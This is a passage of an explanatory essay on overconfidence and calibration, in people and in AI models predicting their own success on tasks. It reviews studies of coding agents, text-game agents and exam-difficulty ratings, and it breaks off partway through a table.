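That confidence is justified if the pairs are drawn at random from German cities. But people who write quizzes like surprising facts, so they may include too many pairs in which the smaller city has the team. The person's confidence would then stay at 91% while accuracy dropped. The remedy is representative sampling, which means defining a natural set, such as all German cities above a certain size, and drawing the questions from it at random.

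Misleading questions can push accuracy well below confidence. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, asked 200 people questions such as whether Denver or Phoenix has a larger population. Their average confidence was 75%, but they got only 45% right, less than the 50% expected from guessing. People are unlikely to do that badly on two-option questions unless something they normally rely on, perhaps how famous a city is, points to the wrong answer.

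In a study by Gigerenzer and colleagues, participants got 72% of representative questions about cities right and 53% of general-knowledge questions, and were overconfident only on the general-knowledge questions. Griffin and Tversky replied that these questions were also much harder, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They then tested people on three topics about American states, with accuracy of 68%, 51% and 49%, and found overconfidence.

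Juslin and colleagues collected 130 sets of results from two-option general-knowledge tests, 35 of them from representative samples of questions. Average confidence was 73% on both the representative samples and the other 95. Accuracy was 72% on the representative samples and 64% on the others, so overconfidence was about 1 point on the representative samples and 9 on the others. To answer Griffin and Tversky, they also compared hard samples of equal difficulty, where accuracy was always below 70% and averaged 65%. Overconfidence was 5 points on the representative samples and 10 on the others. The way researchers choose questions therefore affects overconfidence even at the same level of difficulty, but it doesn't account for all of the overconfidence on hard questions.

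### Noise and luck

Juslin and colleagues argue that much of what remains comes from how researchers measure confidence. One problem is that the scale stops at 50% and 100%. If people know their own chances perfectly but report them with some random error, someone who is certain of an answer can only err downwards, and someone who is guessing can only err upwards. The errors therefore make people look underconfident on easy tests, which contain many near-certain answers, and overconfident on hard tests, which contain many guesses.

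The second problem is luck. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of answers that are correct, and researchers use that same share to measure difficulty, so luck affects both. Suppose a person's true accuracy and average confidence are both 75% on four tests, but by chance the person scores 80% on two of them and 70% on the other two. The two tests with higher scores look easy and show underconfidence of 5 points, while the other two look hard and show overconfidence of 5 points. Researchers can remove this problem by splitting each test in two and using one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence.

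Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 representative samples from their own laboratory. Before correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for every one-point rise in accuracy. This corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.37, the same as the untrained group's in 1980. Correcting only for the ends of the scale reduced the 0.63 figure to 0.41, and correcting only for luck reduced it to 0.42. Correcting for both reduced it to 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On that estimate, people would be overconfident by 3 points on a test where they got half the answers right and underconfident by 6 points on a test where they got every answer right.

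Merkle derived a general condition for the effect. Let f be average confidence on a test and c the share correct. Across a series of tests, overconfidence falls as accuracy rises if and only if

sd(f) × corr(f, c) < sd(c)

where sd is the standard deviation from test to test and corr is the correlation. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the effect must appear whenever average confidence varies less than accuracy. This is nearly always true, because each answer scores either 0 or 1 while confidence usually falls somewhere in between. In Merkle's model, the random error in people's reports would need a variance of about 0.167 before confidence varied as much as accuracy, assuming that their true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Estimates from real data are between 0.015 and 0.03.

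The condition holds for both very good and very bad judges. A student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, ticking confidence levels at random, will show the hard-easy effect. So will someone who states her exact probability of being right on every question, because luck changes her score but not her confidence. Merkle concludes that the presence of the effect can't be used to tell how good a judge is.

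The size of the effect isn't easy to interpret either. Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, simulated tests taken by a judge who always knows the exact probabilities. The judge's average confidence was 75% on tests where it got 75% right, but only 77% where it got 90% right and still 72.7% where it got 60% right. Confidence therefore changed by about 0.14 points for each point of accuracy, far less than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in real people. But luck alone produced scores as low as 60%, which are common in real studies, on only about 0.06% of the simulated tests. Real tests must also differ in the questions themselves, which makes misleading questions and noisy cues possible explanations again.

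Dorst's 2023 paper gives a more general reason why rational people can look overconfident. We should expect a rational person to be right 80% of the time when she is 80% confident only if we know nothing relevant that she doesn't. In one of Dorst's examples, a man is 80% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 70% right. This result raises the probability that he is substantially overconfident from 37.5% to 78%. But if we already know that the test was tricky enough to lower a rational person's success rate by ten points, the same result reduces that probability from 37.5% to 22%, because we would expect a rational person with 80% confidence to get 70% right on such a test. Learning that a test was hard can have this effect if it was hard for reasons the man couldn't have noticed.

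### How much overconfidence is left?

The psychologist Gideon Keren, reviewing the dispute in 1997, argued that the evidence was enough to reject the claim that overconfidence is "entirely a statistical artifact". Juslin and colleagues' corrected data are compatible with his view, because the 95% confidence interval around their final estimate of 0.20 runs from about zero to 0.47, a range that includes a substantial remaining effect. They also acknowledge that errors in their two corrections may add up.

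The correction for the ends of the scale may also remove too much. It treats the scatter in people's reports as random error, but Merkle points out that estimates of this error probably include systematic biases. If so, the correction removes part of the bias it is supposed to reveal. Dorst cites a 1997 study by Budescu and colleagues in which error in reporting confidence was too small to explain the miscalibration they observed.

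Juslin and colleagues also found no study that combined representative questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence, and they take this as evidence against a general bias towards overconfidence. But by their own argument, errors at the ends of the confidence scale push people towards underconfidence on such easy tests, which could cancel out a modest bias towards overconfidence.

Luck is less likely to explain Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 result than the 1977 one, because they sorted the 1980 questions before anyone answered them. The sensitivity they found was still low. But sorting in advance doesn't rule out noisy cues as the explanation, since Expert D would show the same effect on questions sorted that way.

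On two-option general-knowledge questions, people seem to be overconfident by about 1 point on representative samples and about 5 on hard ones. In Juslin and colleagues' model, errors at the ends of the scale would produce roughly 3 of those 5 points. Overconfidence is larger when people give ranges instead of choosing between two answers, and Juslin and colleagues accept that a modest bias contributes to it. Their review left out questions on which participants had extensive professional experience, so it can't explain the internists' 58-point gap on hard cases.

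### Which questions to pass on

When dividing up work, it matters more why people's confidence falls less than their accuracy than whether they are irrational. Expert E has the same accuracy as Expert D on the same 400 questions. E recognises every hard question but is poor at expressing his confidence as a number. He says 75% on all the easy questions and 65% on all the hard ones. His average confidence at each level of difficulty is the same as D's, so the two look identical on a plot of the hard-easy effect.

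Each expert now hands the 200 questions they feel less sure about to a colleague who is 70% accurate on hard and easy questions alike. E hands over all the hard questions, which include 100 of his 120 failures. D hands over the 200 she rated at 60%, which include only 80 of her 120 failures, because she keeps 50 hard questions and gives away 50 easy ones. E and the colleague together answer 320 questions correctly, while D and the colleague answer 300. Either expert alone would answer 280 correctly.

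Like Expert C, E ranks his questions well but states the wrong confidence levels, which feedback can correct. Suppose a weaker colleague gets 60% right on every question. If we took E's stated confidence literally, we would pass no questions to the colleague. Once E's record shows that he gets only 50% right when he says 65%, we would pass on all 200 hard questions, and the total number of correct answers would rise from 280 to 300.

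Feedback can't help D, because her confidence ratings are already correct. She gains nothing by delegating to the weaker colleague, who does no better than she does on the questions she rates at 60% and worse on those she rates at 80%. The colleague would do better than she does on all 200 hard questions, but she can't tell which ones they are. To find them, she needs a better cue or someone else who can see the difficulty, perhaps from a record of how often other people fail similar questions.

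The 1980 results suggest that the trained participants were more like D than like E. Feedback had brought their average confidence within three points of their accuracy, but their sensitivity to difficulty was still only 0.30. If they had sensed difficulty well and only chosen the wrong numbers, the training would probably have raised that figure. This comparison involves small groups answering trivia, so it is far from conclusive for professionals.

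Misleading questions are even worse for delegation. Someone who relies on the football cue feels just as sure when the smaller city has the team, so a rule based on confidence will leave those questions with someone who will get them wrong. This fits Grüning and Krueger's finding that people were slightly more confident in their wrong answers on questions most people missed. Rescaling confidence wouldn't help, because the questions would stay in the same order from least to most confident, and a person or an AI model that had to hand off a fixed number would still keep the misleading ones.

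## Can AI models predict which tasks they will fail?

AI models can usually rank tasks by how likely they are to succeed somewhat better than random guessing would, but the probabilities they state are mostly far too high. Expert C is also overconfident, although few models rank their tasks as well as she does. How poorly models rank tasks and how much they overestimate their chances both depend on how and when researchers measure their confidence.

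### Getting a confidence figure from a model

The simplest way to get a prediction from a model is to ask for its probability of success in the prompt. The model writes an answer such as "85%" as it would write any other text. This method can be used with any chatbot, including those whose developers reveal nothing about their internal workings.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a multiple-choice question has options A to D and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.8, that figure can serve as its confidence in B. For a longer answer, the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the model's confidence.

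Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the answers vary. If seven of ten runs give the same diagnosis, the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times the computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Finally, researchers can train a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They collect questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. It can then predict whether the model will get a new question right before the model starts writing, but this requires access to the activations and a record of past results.

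Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried several of these methods on Anthropic's models of the time. The largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but both accuracy and calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". The models could also judge their own longer answers to a useful degree, and they did better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question.

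The researchers then trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training only on trivia, the classifier could still separate the arithmetic, story-completion and coding questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't. But the probabilities it gave for these new kinds of question were poorly calibrated.

Such a classifier might learn only which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) covers 20 later models on six benchmarks and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. A forecast of general difficulty can still help with routing if it predicts the model's failures, though it may also flag the items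 that people find hard.

Most of the 2022 models had only learned to continue text, and that training rewards accurate probabilities for the next token. Companies now train chatbots further on human ratings of their answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because the scoring systems used in such training favour confident responses. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own models and could largely correct it by making all the probabilities less extreme, much as rescaling corrected Expert C's.

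### Forecasting success on coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks in separate prompts. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by their likelihood of success.

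Reasoning models, which write out a long hidden chain of thought before they answer, could solve a short task in that hidden reasoning and then report how sure they were of the solution, which would no longer be a forecast. The researchers therefore tested reasoning models only if they could turn the reasoning off, as they did for GPT-5.1 and several Claude models. The results for those models show how well they forecast without reasoning, and they might do better with it.

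A further experiment measured what overconfidence costs. A model received nine coding contracts one after another and could accept or decline each. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1, and the researchers picked the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. (A model that can call on a partner for help faces a similar choice.)

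The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so the overconfident ones accepted too much work. The models could see the outcomes of their earlier contracts, but not all of them adjusted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the time, and its profit rose even though its AUROC didn't.

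That is possible because a model that accepts every contract gains nothing from ranking them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the contracts in the half it rates as more likely to succeed, and 40% of the rest. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it accepts only the first half, it earns 20 cents on each, or 10 cents per contract offered. Sonnet 3.5 probably gained by using a ranking it already had. But at the end, every model still predicted success on more than half of the contracts.

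### Asking again during and after the work

On longer tasks, researchers can ask the model for its confidence repeatedly. Barkan and colleagues did this with ten models on 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, asking for a new estimate each time the model ran a command or used some other tool. These repairs take too many steps for a model to finish in its hidden reasoning, so reasoning models could take part as normal.

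The researchers expected the models' estimates to improve as they worked on each task, but mostly they didn't. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The AUROC was significantly higher after the work than at the first step for only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models' confidence quickly rose on repairs that they went on to complete, which raised their AUROC at first. Their confidence then gradually rose on the failing repairs too, and the AUROC fell below its starting point. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

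Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. They had one copy of a model attempt each repair and a separate copy estimate the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the code but not run it. After the attempt, it reviewed the finished repair, and in one version of this review the researchers prompted it to search for bugs before giving its estimate.

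| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Overconfidence before the attempt (points) | 35 | 77 | 37 |
| Overconfidence after a normal review | 39 | 55 | 34 |
| Overconfidence after a bug search | 26 | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after a normal review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

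When Gemini reviewed the repairs, it estimated a 77% chance of success on average, but only 22% succeeded. Its forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ from one task to another.

All three models ranked the tasks slightly less accurately after seeing the finished repair than before the attempt. People in the experiments with dots and anagrams did the opposite. With so few tasks, none of the three differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case where the repair failed, the estimated chance of success before the attempt was 45%, because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which the model might get wrong. The reviewing copy estimated 82% after seeing a repair that looked sensible.

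Telling the reviewer to look for bugs cut overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount on successful and failed repairs, so the bug search didn't help it identify the failed ones, and simple rescaling would have calibrated the model much better. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The bug search may have given those two models new information, but these differences could be due to chance. The bug search also more than doubled the cost of a review.

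Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its actual success rate. But its confidence fell slightly more on successful attempts (46 points) than on failing ones (38 points), so stopping an agent whenever its confidence dropped would have ended successful attempts as well as failing ones.

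All three models' stated probabilities had worse Brier scores than a constant guess at the model's own success rate would have had. Claude solves 27% of such tasks, so guessing 27% every time would score 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.20, while Claude's best score was 0.26. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from its own tests of three prompting methods that agents' confidence is useful for ranking but needs rescaling before anyone reads it as a probability.

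In all of these coding experiments, a task counts as solved only if the solution passes the benchmark's tests. If some tests wrongly reject correct solutions, the models are less overconfident than they look.

### Small models and a large one

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with two far smaller models that can run on a consumer device. The models worked in a computer's command line on tasks such as configuring a system or processing data. Each model estimated its chance of success on a task five times from the description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They then let the model attempt the task up to 32 times, which measures its true chance of success much better than a single attempt does.

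| Model | Solved, easier benchmark | Overconfidence (points) | Brier score | Solved, harder benchmark | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 0.21 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 0.30 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 0.40 | 21.6% | 41 |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, but its Brier score of 0.21 is no better than the 0.20 it would have got by estimating 73% for every task. It also isn't one of the very best systems, which solve 87.4% of the harder benchmark.

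All three models were slightly more overconfident on the harder benchmark, another example of the hard-easy effect. Their predictions fell roughly 80% to 90% as much as their success rates did (calculated from the rounded averages), compared with 37% for the untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 experiment. The comparison is loose, because the difference between two sets of computer tasks may be much easier to notice than the difference between two trivia questions. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Xu and others in which models' calibration on multiple-choice questions responded less to difficulty than people's did.

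On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Qwen's forecast was about right for GLM, which would be consistent with Qwen estimating the task's difficulty without accounting for its own limits. Qwen's forecast was much more accurate on another task, where it predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts. But when Qwen reviewed those 32 attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes.

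This weakness limits how much a small model can gain from trying again. With 32 attempts per task, Tmax-9B solved 84% of the easier benchmark at least once, more than GLM-5.2 solved in a single attempt. But someone still has to pick out the attempt that worked. When each model chose from the same 32 attempts, GLM-5.2 achieved 53% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, while the small models achieved 28% and 31%.

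### Training agents on how their attempts turn out

Better prompts can only bring out what a model can already sense about its chances, whereas training might add to it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to play a text game called ALFWorld, in which an agent carries out household tasks. At every step the agent writes an action and its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. It makes six attempts at each task, and once an attempt is over, every step in it earns a reward for confidence:

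reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the confidence stated at that step, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The reward is one minus the Brier score, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. Earlier methods mostly rewarded the agent when its confidence matched whether the current answer or step was correct. In a long task, it is hard to define whether a step is correct, because many different actions can lead to success.

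Hathidara tested four versions of this reward. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement came from lower confidence in general. Average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Discrimination improved less, with the AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

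A higher AUROC can mean that an agent is better at predicting which tasks it will fail, or which attempts at the same task will fail. Suppose an agent tries two tasks six times each, and succeeds five times on the first and once on the second. If it predicts an 80% chance of success for every attempt at the first task and 20% for every attempt at the second, its AUROC over all 12 attempts is 0.83. Within each task its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives the same probability to the attempts that fail as to those that succeed.

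The trained agent showed much the same pattern. Training raised its AUROC over all attempts from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 at the first step, before the game had responded to any of its actions. Among attempts at the same task, its first-step confidence was still no better than chance. The untrained agent could already rank tasks well after a few steps, so training mainly let it do so earlier. In a second game, TextWorld, the agent got better at telling its own attempts apart in the first few steps, so the limit may not apply everywhere. These results come from small models playing text games, with only one training run for each version of the reward in ALFWorld.

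A routing rule assigns each task before work begins, so it depends on predicting which tasks will fail. Predicting which attempts will fail would instead help decide whether to stop an agent partway through and restart it.

Measuring confidence partway through a task can also mislead because failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. On recorded games, a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, while the trained confidence reached 0.68 to 0.85. A fair test therefore compares attempts at the same stage.

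For a model without such training, asking how confident it is may not be the best way to predict its success. In all three environments that Hathidara recorded, a measure of token-probability concentration predicted the untrained model's success better than its stated confidence did. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor.

### Rating a whole kind of task

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested whether asking a model just once is enough to learn if it is good at a kind of work. They used 31 datasets from fields such as medicine and finance. Before seeing any cases, a model read a description of the task and rated its own skill. Then, for each person or case in the dataset, it gave the probability of some outcome, such as a patient having diabetes.

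For the three weaker models, these ratings were of little or no use. GPT-4o's ratings were somewhat related to its results, but how much its probabilities varied from case to case was a better guide. This spread explained about 60% of the variation in its performance across the datasets, and anyone can calculate it without knowing the correct answers. A model that gives nearly everyone the same probability has probably found nothing in the data to tell them apart.

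Performance also differed greatly between tasks on the same data. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in performance, and differences between tasks on the same dataset accounted for the rest. A hospital that found the model good at predicting one outcome for its patients would have little reason to trust its predictions of another.

Confidence in single cases was more useful. The probabilities were often too high or too low across a whole task, but predictions close to 0 or 1 were more likely to be right than those in the middle. A model could therefore abstain on cases with middling probabilities and pass them on. The AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9. It was lower on tasks where the model predicted less well, so confidence tends to be a weaker warning where mistakes are more common.

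### Do better models predict themselves better?

Newer AI models can often predict which ordinary exam questions they will get wrong. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured 33 models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The average AUROC ranged from 0.573 for Google's Gemma models to 0.777 for Anthropic's models, and it rose over several generations of models. A newer model can score higher either because it is less confident in its wrong answers or because it correctly answers questions that the older model got wrong with high confidence. To separate these explanations, the *Atlas* examined questions that the older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. It found signs that successive versions of Claude Opus had become less confident in the errors that remained.

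In other studies, more capable models are not consistently better at predicting their failures. Among the models that Barkan and colleagues tested on short coding tasks, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, but the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919, but the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano had 0.873 and GPT-5-nano only 0.644. Each model answered just 108 questions, so some of this variation may be noise. One model answered every question correctly with an average confidence of 79%, so models can also be underconfident when the work is easy for them.

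Two models from summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did well at telling AI-generated portraits from real photographs. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.070 and 0.073 for them, compared with 0.098 for the best model tested a month earlier. Part of that improvement may come from more right answers. But the two models were also, on average, up to 12.4 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, compared with 7.8 points for the best earlier model and almost no difference for most.

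GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a stronger version of GPT-5.6 Sol, greatly overestimated its chances on problems at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had the model list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model predicted an average chance of success of 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%.

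| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, far worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by forecasting 10% for every problem. But its AUROC was 0.714, better than the 0.5 expected by chance. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with 7% of the rest. The model often mistook a promising first step for a full proof, much as the reviewers of software repairs had trusted code that looked sensible.

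The way the researchers chose the problems probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence. If its forecasts contain random error, the problems with the highest forecasts will include many that it overrated by chance. The evidence that it ranked the problems well is also thin. Of the nine solutions, two rested on one shared argument and three on another, so there were only about six independent successes. Because the model left out everything it rated below 50%, the experiment can't show whether it can identify the problems it is unlikely to solve, which are the most important ones to route to someone else.

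## Is an item that a model rates as hard also hard for people?

Items that are hard for models tend to be hard for people too, but the correlation is modest. On medical licensing exams, the best models' ratings of how hard each question is for examinees correlate with examinees' results at only about 0.4 to 0.5. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the models' failures and a human scale of difficulty is lower, at about 0.34.

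An item's difficulty is the share of a specified population that fails it, or a scale value fitted to such data. The population can be people or models, so the same item can have two difficulties. Self-rated difficulty is a model's own rating of how hard an item is, and it may match either of these or neither.

### Hard for whom?

When a model rates a question 7 out of 10 for difficulty, the rating may be an estimate of the model's own chance of failure, an estimate of the share of people who would fail, or a reaction to surface features such as length and technical vocabulary.

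A question can be easy for a model but hard for people, as an example from the US licensing exam for physician assistants shows. A woman wants a copper contraceptive coil. Her history includes endometriosis, a blood clot, an ectopic pregnancy, chlamydia and Wilson disease, and examinees must say which of these rules the coil out. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. Answering requires only one rarely taught fact, yet the question falls in the second-hardest fifth of those that Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) used to study difficulty in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*. A model that has memorised the fact should predict that it will answer correctly, but should still rate the question as hard for examinees. A model that merely counted the medical terms might also rate it as hard, but it would give the same rating to an easy question with an equally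 long history.

The wording of the request determines which of these a model should estimate. "How likely are you to get this right?" asks for a self-prediction, and "What share of final-year students would get this right?" asks for human difficulty. "How hard is this?" could mean either. Xiong and colleagues asked for human difficulty by naming the examinees and defining the scale as the share of them who answered correctly. They also told the models that examinees could see pictures missing from the text, so the missing pictures should not make a question count as harder. A model estimating its own chances would have had to count those questions as harder.

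In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label questions from a college-admission test of reading and writing as easy, medium or hard. In some prompts, they told the model to respond as a weak, average or good student. They measured agreement with the test's own labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5's agreement was 0.14 without a role, 0.12 as a good student and 0.43 as a weak one. Without a role, it seems to have rated the questions by the standard of an able student, possibly by its own ability. The role made much less difference for most of the other models, so changing the prompt's wording isn't a reliable way to improve agreement.

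How well surface features predict a question's difficulty depends on the exam. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 12,038 medical licensing questions in which no single feature correlated with difficulty at more than about 0.11. But on the reading and writing test, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on linguistic features of the questions and their explained answers, and its difficulty labels correlated with the true ones at 0.55.

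### One ordering for everyone

Exam designers often measure difficulty with the Rasch model, which places the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties from a table of who got which items right.

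The Rasch formula subtracts the same item difficulty from every test-taker's ability, so an item that is harder for one must be harder for all. If people and models fit on one Rasch scale, whichever had the higher ability would be more likely to get each item right. On accuracy alone, there would be no reason to give any item to the one with lower ability.

Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 for people, and the people have an ability of 0 and the models an ability of 1. The order of difficulty for the models may be the same as for people, or the reverse.

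| Item | People | Models, same order | Models, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| Q | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| R | 27% | 50% | 88% |

The models average 70% in both columns, so we can't tell from their overall score which column is correct. If the order of difficulty is the same for models and people, the models do better than people on every item. If it is reversed, people do 23 points better than the models on item P and 61 points worse on item R.

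Fitting one Rasch model to people and AI models together would hide the reversal. With equal numbers of each, the fitted model would show the three items as almost equally hard and the AI models scoring about 20 points higher than people on each, because an item's fitted difficulty depends on how many test-takers got it right, regardless of which ones.

Researchers can overlook this property. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Rasch model to 35 AI models' answers to 2,000 mathematics questions. Thirteen models solved each of two questions, but the fitted difficulties were 0.60 and 0.78, which the paper attributes to stronger models having solved the 0.60 question. When every model has answered every question, however, a Rasch model gives the same difficulty to questions solved by the same number of models. The gap more likely comes from the 400 simulated test-takers added to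 the data, or from approximations in the fitting.

A common extension, which *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses, multiplies ability by a number that differs from item to item. The difficulty order of two items can then reverse as ability rises, so weak and strong test-takers may find different items hard. But all test-takers of equal ability still have the same ordering, so the extension cannot represent a person and a model with the same overall ability and opposite strengths.

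### Do models fail where people fail?

Researchers call the agreement between what is hard for people and what is hard for models "difficulty concordance". *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions that were easy for people were also easy for several model families of the time. But the larger and more heavily trained models made mistakes even on the easiest questions, and people checking the answers did not reliably notice them. These models also gave plausible wrong answers much more often than earlier models, which had often avoided the question instead.

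Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) found a weaker match in *GAOKAO-Eval*. They gave models China's college entrance exam and fitted a Rasch curve relating the models' scores to question difficulty. The curve's R-squared was −0.23, so it predicted the scores worse than their average would have. The difficulty values came from human annotation combined with models' judgements, not from examinees' results, so errors in those values may explain part of the poor fit.

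Later models are far more accurate, but the difficulty of a question for them still doesn't closely match its difficulty for people. Li and colleagues used questions that each had a difficulty level on a scale developed for mathematics competitions. The average accuracy of the 35 models at each level tended to fall as the level rose, with a rank correlation of −0.52. Across individual questions, the level correlated at only 0.34 with both the models' error rate and the fitted difficulty. If we pick two questions from different levels, the higher-level one is harder for the models a little over 60% of the time (calculated from another statistic in the same study).

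The competition levels follow a human standard, but they don't measure how often people fail. Li and colleagues note that language models can now assign such levels automatically, so the comparison may not involve much human judgement. Wang and colleagues cite a more direct test from 2024, in which Park and others estimated the difficulty of questions by fitting a Rasch model to the answers of 65 language models. These estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with the difficulties from the questions' ordinary calibration, which normally relies on the answers of human test-takers.

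Qu and colleagues compared 140 models' results on 500 mathematics problems with the difficulty levels, from 1 to 5, that people had assigned to those problems. The median difficulty fitted to the models' results generally rose with the human level, with exceptions such as the level 1 geometry problems. The fitted difficulties varied more at the harder levels, so human labels are least useful for predicting a model's chances on the problems where a warning is most needed.

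These fitted difficulties also combine results from models of very different ability. In Li and colleagues' data, the weakest model solved 13% of the questions and the strongest solved 95%. The strongest model may therefore solve a question that most of the 35 models fail. This matters because a hospital or company deciding what to delegate usually has one particular model in mind.

Changes that people might hardly notice can make a question harder for models. Li and colleagues trained a model to rewrite mathematics questions to make them harder for other models. They then selected the rewrites that changed only the wording or numbers, or added irrelevant details. Accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on questions that had been easy for models, and from 63% to 44% on those that had been hard. Li and colleagues assume that the new versions are no harder for people, but they didn't test this. If they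 are right, a person's sense that two questions are equally difficult is a poor guide to whether a model will solve both.

The match between human and model difficulty is weakest in marking schoolwork. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short written answers. Tasks that were harder for human markers were not detectably harder for the models, and some of the easiest tasks for people were the hardest for models. The paper measured human difficulty by how little the human markers agreed with each other, not by how hard the children found the questions. The 890 results cover only ten questions, so there were only ten values of human difficulty to compare, and a moderate relation could easily go undetected.

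### Rating difficulty on people's behalf

A model that fails on different questions than people do might still predict which ones people find hard. Xiong and colleagues tested this with 201 questions from the US licensing exam for doctors and 158 from the one for physician assistants. Twelve models rated each question from 0 (easiest for examinees) to 100 (hardest). The questions were spread roughly evenly over the scale, so accurate ratings would have averaged about 50.

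| Model | Rank correlation, doctors | Rank correlation, physician assistants | Average rating, doctors | Average rating, physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
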